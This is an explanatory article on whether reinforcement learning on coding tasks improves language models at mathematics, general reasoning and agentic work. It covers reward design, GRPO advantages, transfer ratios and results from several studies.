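# Does reinforcement learning on code improve language models at anything besides code?

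## How models are trained on code and how transfer is measured

A large language model learns in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

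Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can score a program by running it and checking the output. Legal advice has no such check, or only an expensive one. Developers therefore train models heavily on code. In published experiments, mostly on small open models, this training has sometimes improved performance on other tasks, such as mathematics or office work, sometimes left it unchanged, and sometimes made it worse.

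The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier work usually scored answers with a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions where a program can verify that the answer complies. Coding RL is reinforcement learning on programming tasks only.

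### One training step

A training step begins with a task, such as a programming contest problem. The model makes several complete attempts at it, known as rollouts. Software extracts the code from each rollout and runs it against tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. The test results determine a reward, and an algorithm uses it to update the model's parameters. A reward that comes from running the code is called an execution reward.

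In the strictest version, used by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *AceReason-Nemotron*, a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test within the time limit, and 0 otherwise. Wrong programs earn the reward if the tests miss edge cases, and correct programs miss out on it if the tests accept only one of several valid outputs. Chen and colleagues discarded problems with either flaw and kept 8,520. Checking programs is also slow. With 64 parallel workers, verifying 1,024 programs took about 552 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for the same number of mathematics answers.

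The usual update algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8] = 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six. (Dividing by the group size, 8, is the convention that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Some software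 divides by 7 instead, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

Rare successes count for more. With a single pass in 8, that rollout's advantage would be +2.65.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the algorithm doesn't isolate the line of code, or the sentence of reasoning before it, that made the program work. If the model tests an edge case in a passing rollout, training reinforces that habit as much as the code itself, and it does the same for a pointless digression. This is one reason to think that coding RL could affect other tasks, for better or worse.

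When all 8 rollouts pass, or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. These uniform groups are common. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that if each rollout passes with probability q, a group of 8 is uniform with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is 43% for a task the model solves one time in ten, and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, filters out uniform groups during training, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, removed many tasks likely to produce uniform groups before training, dropping problems that a weaker model solved in all 8 attempts and problems that a much stronger one never solved. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit, so that rollouts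 in a group could earn different rewards even when none succeeded completely.

Whichever remedy developers choose, a model learns mainly from tasks it sometimes solves. Two models trained on the same problems may therefore learn from quite different subsets of them.

### Short problems and repository work

Models are trained on two different kinds of code task. One is the short, self-contained programming problem, in which the model reads a statement, reasons, and writes one program. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained on 12,000 such problems, with a cap of 4,096 tokens during training and a 30-second limit on running the code.

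Repository work starts from an existing codebase, often with hundreds of files, and a request to fix a bug or add a feature. The model usually acts as a software agent, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, over many steps. A program called the harness determines the model's tools, prompts and control loop. The harness in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), also from Xiaomi, gives the model three tools, for running shell commands, editing text in files and ending the attempt. Rollouts get long, averaging roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens in *MiMo-V2.6*, where coding is one of several kinds of task.

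Tests can grade this work too, though the grading needs more care. In Mehta and colleagues' repository tasks, hidden tests of the new behaviour fail on the original code and pass on a correct solution, while a second set of tests checks that existing behaviour still works. The reward is the share of new-behaviour tests that pass, but it falls to zero if any test in the second set fails. For example, an agent that passes 3 of 12 new-behaviour tests scores 0.25 if it breaks nothing, but an agent that passes all 12 scores 0 if it fails one test of existing behaviour.

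Some studies of repository work run no tests at all during training. They reward the model for resembling a reference patch, the change that a human developer actually made. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, compared the two patches with a standard Python text-matching routine, which returns a number between 0 and 1, and gave −1 for a badly formatted answer. Wang and colleagues had another language model judge whether the two patches meant the same thing. The attraction is scale. Running tests requires a working installation of every project, and Wang and colleagues noted that this had held earlier efforts to about 10,000 tasks. (Laboratories with enough hardware have since got past that: *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes more than 100,000 code tasks and a cluster running over 10,000 environments at once.)

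Similarity to the developer's fix is a weaker signal than execution, because text matching can give a low score to a correct fix that takes a different route and a high score to a near-copy with a mistake that breaks it. In both of these studies, the model also received the relevant files in its prompt and wrote its edit in one go. It ran no commands and saw no results, so nothing it learned came from operating a computer.

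### Starting models

An RL run begins with a starting model, which is usually one of three kinds. A base model has only been pretrained. An instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions, usually through SFT and training on human preferences. A distilled reasoning model has been trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning, and it already works through problems at length before RL.

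These differences affect what a gain means. A base model may be able to solve a problem but be marked wrong because its answer is in the wrong format, so a rise in its score can reflect better formatting as much as better reasoning. A distilled model has less room to improve through formatting. Li and colleagues trained a base model and an instruct model from the same family on the same coding data. Most scores outside coding fell for the base model and rose for the instruct model.

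The terminology in the literature is confusing. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "base model" to mean any model before RL training, including instruct and distilled models.

### The transfer ratio

Measuring transfer requires testing a model on both the kind of task it trained on (in-domain) and other kinds of tasks (out-of-domain). Most scores are pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. Some studies also report pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

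The transfer ratio is the out-of-domain gain divided by the in-domain gain from the same run, both in percentage points. If coding RL raises a model's score from 40% to 50% on coding tests and from 60% to 64% on mathematics, the ratio is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, meaning the model gains 0.4 points in mathematics for each point in coding. If its mathematics score instead fell from 60% to 57%, the ratio would be −0.3. The table adds two invented runs for which the ratio is misleading.

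| Invented run | Coding gain (points) | Mathematics gain (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +4 | 0.4 |
| B | +10 | −3 | −0.3 |
| C | +0.5 | +2 | 4 |
| D | −2 | −4 | 2 |

Run C's coding gain is so small that it may be noise, which makes the run's apparently large transfer unreliable. If the true coding gain could be one point above or below the measured one, the ratio in run A would range from 0.36 to 0.44. In run C, the coding gain could be anything from −0.5 to +1.5, so the ratio could be positive, negative or undefined. For a given out-of-domain gain, a small error in the in-domain gain shifts the ratio by an amount inversely proportional to the square of the in-domain gain, so the same error shifts the ratio four times as much when the in-domain gain is half as large. Errors of a point or more are common. AIME, a widely used mathematics competition, has 30 problems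 a year, so one extra correct answer in a single run adds 3.3 points.

Run D is worse. The model declined at everything, and the ratio is a healthy-looking 2.

Both cases occur in real data. Hu and colleagues found that DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a released model trained with RL on code, scored 1.87 points below its starting model on coding and 5.68 points below it on everything else, a ratio of about +3. OREAL-7B, a mathematics model in the same comparison, lost 0.41 points in-domain and gained 8.44 elsewhere, a ratio of about −21. Neither ratio is useful, because a ratio is worth reporting only when the in-domain gain is clearly positive and large compared with the noise. Even then, both gains should be reported with it.

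The best-known published measure is similar to the transfer ratio but uses relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) defines this measure, the Transferability Index, for models trained on mathematics. The index averages the relative gains over the benchmarks in each group, divides the average for the other group by the average for mathematics, and multiplies by 100. One of the paper's fine-tuned models scores +741.5 on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The denominator was small because the model's average mathematics score rose by less than 5 points, and the numerator comes almost entirely from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without that benchmark the index would be negative, since the model's scores fell on two of the other three. In percentage points,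 the same run has a transfer ratio of about 3, which is still inflated but much less so.

Papers differ on which tasks count as out-of-domain. Wei and colleagues report gains on five out-of-domain tasks, but three of them are other types of coding task: writing single functions, using software libraries, and reasoning about what code does. Hu and colleagues would count all three as in-domain. Mehta and colleagues test transfer to unfamiliar coding benchmarks and harnesses, which is narrower than testing whether coding RL helps with mathematics or law.

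### Four kinds of study

The simplest kind of study compares released models with their starting models, as Hu and colleagues did for 18 models on 16 benchmarks. This lets researchers cover many training recipes without training the models themselves, and the results apply to models that people use. But the recipes differ in data, algorithm and length of training, and many mix code with mathematics, so it is hard to attribute a difference in scores to the code. The sample is probably also skewed toward successful models, because developers seldom publish their failures and Hu and colleagues drew their initial pool from models with at least ten likes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

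Training one model on a single domain removes most of these problems. Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model under the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain (code, mathematics or knowledge-heavy subjects). If only the coding copy changes in some respect, the coding data are the likely cause. This is the best design for establishing cause and effect, but researchers can rarely afford it for large models or long runs. Results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model after one pass through the data may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

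A third design adds a coding stage to a longer training sequence and tests the model before and after. Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics first and code second. Wang and colleagues ran five RL stages, with short programming problems fourth and repository repair last, and published scores after each. This design measures the effect of coding RL on a model that has already had the other training, which is often what a developer wants to know, but it is less informative about coding RL by itself. The 14-billion-parameter model of Wang and colleagues already scored 90.4% on AIME 2024 when its coding stage began. A flat mathematics score after that stage could mean that training on code doesn't improve mathematics, or that earlier stages had already produced the improvement it would have given.

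The largest runs appear only in laboratory reports, which sometimes include an ablation, a comparison that isolates one ingredient of the training method. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* charts scores in mathematics, general reasoning and other agent work while a 309-billion-parameter model trains as a code agent across about 120,000 environments. No academic group in this literature works at that scale. But the laboratory chooses which comparisons to publish, and the chart includes no repeated runs and no matching run on other data. Many reports include no ablation. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger *MiMo-V2.6* model, with about 25,000 rollouts in every step, but it trained the model on coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from code.

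### Three outcomes and three views

Whatever the study design, out-of-domain scores can rise, stay the same or fall. Wei and colleagues reported improvement in mathematics and general language understanding. Wang and colleagues found minimal effects outside coding, which they attributed mostly to ordinary variation between measurements. Li and colleagues found that their base model's scores fell. A finding of no change needs the most caution, because a small benchmark can easily miss a real effect of one point. It may still satisfy a developer who wants a better coding model without losing ability elsewhere.

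These results have three competing explanations. Wei and colleagues and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* support the broad-transfer view, that training on code teaches ways of reasoning or carrying out tasks that are useful well outside software. Hu and colleagues argue that gains extend only to tasks whose reasoning resembles that of the training tasks, so code may help with mathematics but not with law or medicine. The third explanation, elicitation, is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already had. Elicitation is compatible with gains on unrelated tests, because an ability that coding tasks bring out may be useful elsewhere.

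## The view that coding practice teaches general reasoning

The broad-transfer view is based on what programming requires. A computer runs exactly what the program specifies and does not fill in gaps the way a person would. To write code that works, a model must therefore spell out every step, keep track of how values change, and handle unusual inputs. Running the code also exposes mistakes that a reader might miss.

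During reinforcement learning on code, a model reasoning about a program sometimes questions its own assumptions, splits the problem into parts, or abandons one approach for another. If rollouts with these habits pass the tests more often, training makes the habits more common. The model writes this reasoning in ordinary language, with the same parameters it uses for geometry problems, so it may begin to check its geometry more carefully too.

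Wei and colleagues give examples of all three habits. While fixing a program that dropped single quotes from to-do comments, their model first identified one line as the possible cause, ruled it out, and found the fault elsewhere. Given a simple function to write, its reasoning covered edge cases and compared several ways of writing the function. On a mathematics problem about two ellipses, it worked out the intersection points and then the side lengths one at a time. These excerpts show that the trained model has the habits, but not that training strengthened them, since the starting model may have reasoned in much the same way.

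*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues for code over other checkable tasks because programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation. Code therefore offers an unlimited variety of tasks, and a computer can check them all.

If the argument is right, coding RL should help most with problems that take several steps of reasoning, and least with questions that mainly require recalling facts.

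### Training on bug repair alone

Wei and colleagues' experiment is the best-known evidence for this view. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 32 tasks per step, or about 820,000 rollouts in total. In each task, the model had to fix a reported bug, and the prompt included both relevant and irrelevant files. The tasks came from changes that developers had accepted on GitHub.

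On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, the model's success rate rose from 5.4% to 34.8% when it was given the right files and one attempt. Wei and colleagues then tested it on other tasks, alongside a model they had trained by SFT on worked solutions to the same training issues, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Starting model | SFT model | RL model | Change from RL |
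|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Writes short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 | +3.7 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (instructions) | Writes code using software libraries | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 | 0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (completion) | Completes code using software libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 0 |
| CRUXEval-I | Infers a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 | +11.1 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicts a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 | +13.6 |
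| MATH (strict format) | Solves competition mathematics | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 | +10.5 |
| MATH (lenient format) | Solves competition mathematics | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 | +2.8 |
| MMLU | Answers questions in many academic subjects | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 | +0.33 |

The results seem to match the prediction. The big gains are in mathematics and in tracing what a program does, while MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, barely moved. With about 14,000 questions, MMLU has a sampling error of roughly 0.3 points, so its gain could easily be chance. The paper's abstract lists library use among the abilities that improved, but neither library score changed. On CRUXEval-O, the SFT model gained 13.2 points, almost as much as the RL model, so that improvement doesn't seem to need reinforcement learning. Because CRUXEval is also a test about code, mathematics is the main evidence of transfer outside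 programming.

Most of the mathematics gain comes from formatting. Strict scoring accepts an answer only if the model writes it after the word "Answer", while lenient scoring also accepts an answer in a box. The RL model scores 73.7% either way, but the starting model scores 63.2% under strict scoring and 70.9% under lenient scoring. So 7.7 of the 10.5 points come from answers that the starting model got right but formatted wrongly. The other 2.8 points may reflect better reasoning, though that estimate is based on one trained model and one answer per problem.

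The formatting improved because training penalized badly formatted edits, and the share of edits the model formatted correctly rose from 12.2% to 95.6%. In a sense this is real transfer, and useful to developers, because the model learned to follow output instructions on code and then followed them in mathematics. But it isn't the careful, self-checking thought that coding practice is supposed to teach.

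Formatting also inflates the in-domain gain. The starting model produced usable edits for 12.2% of issues and fixed 5.4%, so about 44% of its usable edits worked, compared with 36% for the RL model. That comparison favors the starting model, which probably produced usable edits for the easier issues. Still, the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% does not show a sixfold improvement in debugging. The transfer ratio from repair to mathematics is 0.36 with strict scoring and 0.10 with lenient scoring, and neither is a clean measure of reasoning.

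The choice of mathematics scoring also affects the comparison with SFT. Wei and colleagues conclude that SFT made the model worse on average outside issue repair. Averaged over the five task categories, the SFT model's score fell 1.3 points with strict scoring but rose 0.7 points with lenient scoring. The RL model did better under both, gaining 5.4 and 3.8 points respectively.

The argument relies on executing code, but this training run rewarded similarity to the developer's patch. When Wei and colleagues tried a stricter reward, 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the average reward stayed near zero and the model learned less about repair. The similarity reward worked because it gave credit for getting close. Whatever the model gained in reasoning came from practice at reading code, finding faults and writing edits.

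### A model that sets its own code tasks

Zhao and colleagues did use execution, and their mathematics gains were much larger. In their method, one model invents coding tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. People supply no problems, and the process can start from a single program that returns its input.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list returns 6 for the input [1, 2, 4]. In a deduction task, the model is given the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it is given the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output, so [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 4]. In an induction task, it is given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests that program on examples the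 model wasn't given.

Before using a proposed task, the system runs the program twice to check that it finishes without an error and gives the same output each time. It also rejects programs that use certain risky packages. The model then attempts the task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, it gets no reward for proposing the task. Otherwise the reward for proposing is 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved in 2 attempts out of 8 earns 0.75 and one solved in 7 out of 8 earns 0.125. As a solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. Together these rewards push it to invent tasks that it finds difficult but can sometimes solve.

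Zhao and colleagues trained six base models this way. The table gives average scores for five of them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The "Coder" models had extra pretraining on code.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Mathematics gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | +7.7 |
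| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | +22.8 |

These gains are too large to be noise. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 93 more of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The three smallest of the six benchmarks are weaker evidence, because they have only 100 problems in total, and the model solved 13 more of them.

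Zhao and colleagues point to the two 7-billion-parameter models. The Coder version started 3.6 points behind in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, which they take as a sign that coding skill amplifies what a model learns about reasoning. A 0.7-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence for that.

Their ablations on Qwen2.5-7B are more persuasive. The model averaged 32.0 in mathematics when trained only on deduction tasks, 33.3 when abduction tasks were added, and 38.4 when induction tasks were added as well. Its coding average stayed between 54.2 and 55.2. More varied practice went with better mathematics, as we would expect if coding practice teaches general reasoning. If the training had only taught the model to present its answers properly, the mix of tasks should have made little difference. The model's behaviour also fits this view. Its answers grew longest on abduction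 tasks, where it tried one input after another until the output matched, and on induction tasks it often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in its code.

Strangely, though, mathematics improved much more than coding. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gained 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.6 in coding, a transfer ratio of 6.3. A likely explanation is that the starting scores understate what these models could do. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Coder model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one, which makes little sense if the scores measure ability. Base models often fail to work through a problem or finish with a clear answer, and almost any RL run will correct that.

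In the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the developers made from Qwen2.5-7B by ordinary post-training, averages 37.0 in mathematics. Training the base model on code tasks it set itself raised its average by 10.9 points to 38.4. Matching the instruct model without any human-written problems is impressive, but 9.5 of those points only bring the base model up to the level of ordinary post-training.

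Zhao and colleagues also compared their models with six others trained by RL on existing collections of coding problems. Those six gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, partly because four of them started from the instruct model, which had less room to improve. The other two started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gained about 4 points, whereas training on self-set tasks from the same starting model produced a gain of 15.2. The training recipes differed in more than their tasks, so the larger gain could come from the variety of the problems or from something else in the training.

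*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models before and after training. The trained models did better when given few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the starting models scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the starting models could already find most of the solutions and that training made those solutions easier to find.

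### Edge cases in mathematics answers

If coding practice teaches general reasoning habits, it should also make a model better at mathematics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. The paper mainly presents a training method that keeps the model's predictions for predictable tokens, such as facts and word endings, close to those of the starting model, while letting its predictions for uncertain tokens, where reasoning can branch, change more freely. An appendix compares RL on code alone, using 6,753 programming problems with tests, to RL on mathematics alone.

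Code-only training raised scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and mathematics-only training raised coding scores. The appendix charts these gains but doesn't state their size or name the starting model. The code models in the main paper were built from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-4B, so the result probably concerns a small model.

In an error analysis, Liu and colleagues compared answers before and after training. The trained models organized their answers more clearly, summarized their earlier steps more accurately, and paid more attention to edge cases and boundary conditions. The attention to edge cases was especially clear in the model trained on code. Programs often fail on an empty list or a zero, and mathematical arguments can fail in a similar way, for example by dividing by an expression that might be zero. This habit plausibly comes from programming, so its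 appearance in mathematics is the most direct evidence for the mechanism that the broad-transfer view proposes.

It is still a description, without counts of how often each habit appeared. The rest of the analysis fits the elicitation view equally well. The model improved most on problems it already solved fairly often before training, and this mattered more than the problems' topic. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had explained transfer from mathematics to code by shared topics, such as algebra and counting. Liu and colleagues found no sign of new knowledge in the improved answers, and they conclude that RL helps a model organize abilities it already has.

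Perhaps the two views are closer here than they seem. If a model already knew how to check a boundary case and practice on code made it do so reliably, one could say either that it learned nothing or that it became a better reasoner.

### Stronger starting models

These results all date from 2025, and newer models far outperform the ones tested. The better of the two 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models scored 13.3% on AIME 2025 after training. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a model of the same size that scored 79.6% before its RL stage began. Newer models like this already reason at length and check their own work. If those habits are what coding practice teaches, these models may have little left to learn from it.

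*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) reran the Absolute Zero method on four already post-trained models, with three runs for each. Average mathematics scores rose by 1.1 and 0.9 points on two Llama instruct models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. On two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters, a distilled Llama and Qwen3-8B, the averages fell by 0.3 and 2.0 points. Scores on general reasoning tests changed by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. All of these changes are much smaller than the double-digit gains on base models.

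Kwan and colleagues' results for Absolute Zero call for caution because they were testing it as a rival to their own method. They also used less than a third of the original learning rate, which governs the size of each update. Ordinary RL on mathematics problems did little for the two reasoning models either, adding 0.9 points at best. The models may have had little room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kwan and colleagues' method, in which the model sets itself varied mathematics problems, added 3.7 and 2.4 points to the same models.

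The ablations in *Falcon-H1R* give a similar result. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the developers ran RL on code alone until performance levelled off. The score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, rose from 64.6% to 70.8%. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, went from 79.6% to 79.2%, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, went from 60.4% to 59.7%. These last two changes are small, and are better described as no transfer than as the loss in mathematics and science that the paper reports. At the paper's usual 16 attempts per problem, the AIME change is about 2 attempts out of 480. The model again had room to improve, since RL on mathematics alone raised its AIME score to 83.1%.

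Neither experiment repeated Wei and colleagues' run at a larger scale. Both used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and trained them on short, self-contained tasks. A proponent of broad transfer could reasonably reply that repairing real software exercises more of a model's reasoning than solving a contest problem does, or that transfer appears only in larger models. Zhao and colleagues' gains did grow with model size, but the understated starting scores make that trend hard to trust. A much better test would be to repeat the repair run on a large model that already reasons well, with lenient scoring from the start.

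### Whether code is special

In the *Falcon-H1R* ablations, transfer ran mainly from mathematics to code. RL on mathematics alone raised the coding score by 4.0 points, but RL on code alone did not improve the mathematics score. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry when Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, is trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics solutions improved its judgement of code, but training on code brought only marginal and unstable gains in mathematics.

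That paper attributes the difference partly to imperfect tests, which give a noisier signal than checking a mathematical answer. This is a difficulty for the broad-transfer view, because the case for code began with its exactness, and the reward is only as exact as the test suite.

Other kinds of training seem to produce similar benefits. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on mathematics, web and chat prompts each raised a base model's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by 24 to 26 points. In an earlier run by Mehta and colleagues, training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's score on a benchmark of repository work from 20.5% to 26.3%. If so many kinds of practice help, code may be useful mainly because its tasks are plentiful and easy to check.

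The broad-transfer view explains Zhao and colleagues' ablations well, where varied tasks improved mathematics and left coding almost unchanged. It also fits the attention to edge cases that Liu and colleagues noticed. It does not yet explain why the benefit vanishes in small reasoning models that can improve at mathematics by other means. A model may need to acquire habits such as self-checking only once. After that, further progress in mathematics would depend on practice with mathematics, and more practice with code would mostly improve coding.

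## The view that software work teaches agents general working habits

Contest problems and one-shot repairs give a model practice in reasoning but little in managing a long job. A software agent may need a hundred steps or more to add a feature. It can understand every part of the work and still fail because it forgot one instruction or stopped too early. People make the same mistakes with budgets and travel plans. Mehta and colleagues argue that their model already had most of the knowledge it needed for new benchmarks, and that what it carried over from its training tasks was a way of finishing work. If they are right, the benefit may extend beyond software.

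On this view, software work teaches agents four habits that aren't specific to programming. The agent keeps track of every requirement until the end. It tests what the request asked for, including cases its own solution wasn't built around. It avoids breaking what already works. When it has no correct answer to compare with, it builds an independent check.

### Training on 1,700 coding tasks

Mehta and colleagues started from an open model with a trillion parameters, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) describes as built for long software projects. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of extra coding RL on a model already specialized in software work.

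Experts wrote 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks, in which the agent works from the command line to produce a specified result. The repository requests spell out their requirements one by one, including what must stay unchanged. The agent never sees the tests for the new behaviour. The reward is:

reward = (share of requested checks passed) × (1 if all tests of existing behaviour pass, otherwise 0)

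The second factor is zero if the agent breaks any existing feature. An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks without breaking anything earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks a feature earns nothing. Terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so only the first factor applies to them.

For example, if three of eight rollouts break nothing and pass 6, 9 and 11 of the 12 checks, while the other five each break something, the rewards are 0.5, 0.75, 0.92 and five zeros. The advantages are +0.63, +1.31 and +1.77 for the three that break nothing and −0.74 for each of the others. The model would learn nothing from this group under a pass/fail reward, because no rollout succeeded completely. With partial credit but no gate, a rollout that passed all 12 checks by breaking an old feature would get the highest advantage in the group.

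The run was small. The model went through the tasks about once, making roughly 13,800 attempts, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter). The algorithm was GSPO, a variant of GRPO with the same advantage formula.

### Gains on six benchmarks

The trained model improved on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. The intervals in the table show how much chance in a single run could change each gain.

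| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in repositories | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to repositories | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line tasks | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
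| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over hours | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

Three of the intervals include zero, but together the results are hard to attribute to chance. The pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, when Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 are counted as one benchmark. Four of the benchmarks came out after the company had collected its training tasks, so nobody could have written the tasks to match them. Mehta and colleagues also chose the final version of the model in advance and tuned no settings on the benchmarks. But they trained only one model and ran it once on each benchmark, so the intervals don't measure how much the results of a second training run might differ.

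There is less evidence that the gains hold in a different harness. Training used a simple loop in which the agent only issues shell commands, and four of the benchmarks used a similar loop. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.1, run in a harness called Terminus 2, and SWE-Marathon, run in Anthropic's Claude Code. The SWE-Marathon gain amounts to four extra tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mehta and colleagues took the starting model's score from an outside evaluator instead of running the model themselves. Such scores can differ between setups. On DeepSWE, the starting model's public score was 31.0%, but it scored 26.5% in their own run. But a second outside evaluator got almost the same Terminal-Bench score, 67.0%, so a large error in that baseline is unlikely.

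All six are coding or terminal benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 3 has the widest range, with tasks in science, hardware and media as well as software. Its developers say agents must deliver results such as music scores, computer-aided designs and business decisions. Mehta and colleagues report only the overall score, so the gain could be entirely in software tasks. A breakdown by domain would show little, because the model solved only 8 tasks after training and 1 before. The 12.1% score excludes eight attempts that failed because of the harness, and counting them as failures gives 10.8%. The best models solved about 34% of tasks when the benchmark came out in July 2026.

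### How the trained agent worked differently

To find out what had changed, Mehta and colleagues first looked at how the starting model failed. Most of its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE came close. The median failure passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failures broke nothing that had worked before. An agent like this plausibly has most of the knowledge it needs and would gain a lot from being more thorough. Because only about 13 of the 83 failures broke existing features, there is also a limit to how much the regression gate can explain on this benchmark.

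They then compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks. One request listed 20 requirements for FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services. The eighteenth was to add two functions to a particular object. The starting model wrote both functions but left them outside the object, so it failed the 16 of 137 tests that checked for them inside it. The trained model put them in the object and passed every test.

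In the second case, the task was to write a program that solved a two-dimensional equation, with no correct solutions to compare against. The starting model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional and tested its program on data built from the same assumption, so the test could not expose the mistake. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked that its program recovered the solution. (You could test a division program the same way, by multiplying 17 by 23 and checking that 391 ÷ 23 gives 17.) The check revealed an instability, which the model dealt with before submitting.

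The other two failures were testing too narrowly and silently breaking something. In one task, the starting model tested only the form of function its code already supported, although the request also required another. In the other task, it stopped a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, but did so partly by deleting two components it should have kept.

Mehta and colleagues trace each habit to the training setup. Partial credit makes every requirement count, the gate penalizes damage, and hidden tests force the agent to find its own evidence that the work is correct. Their explanation is sensible, but they didn't test it by training a second model without the gate or with a pass/fail reward.

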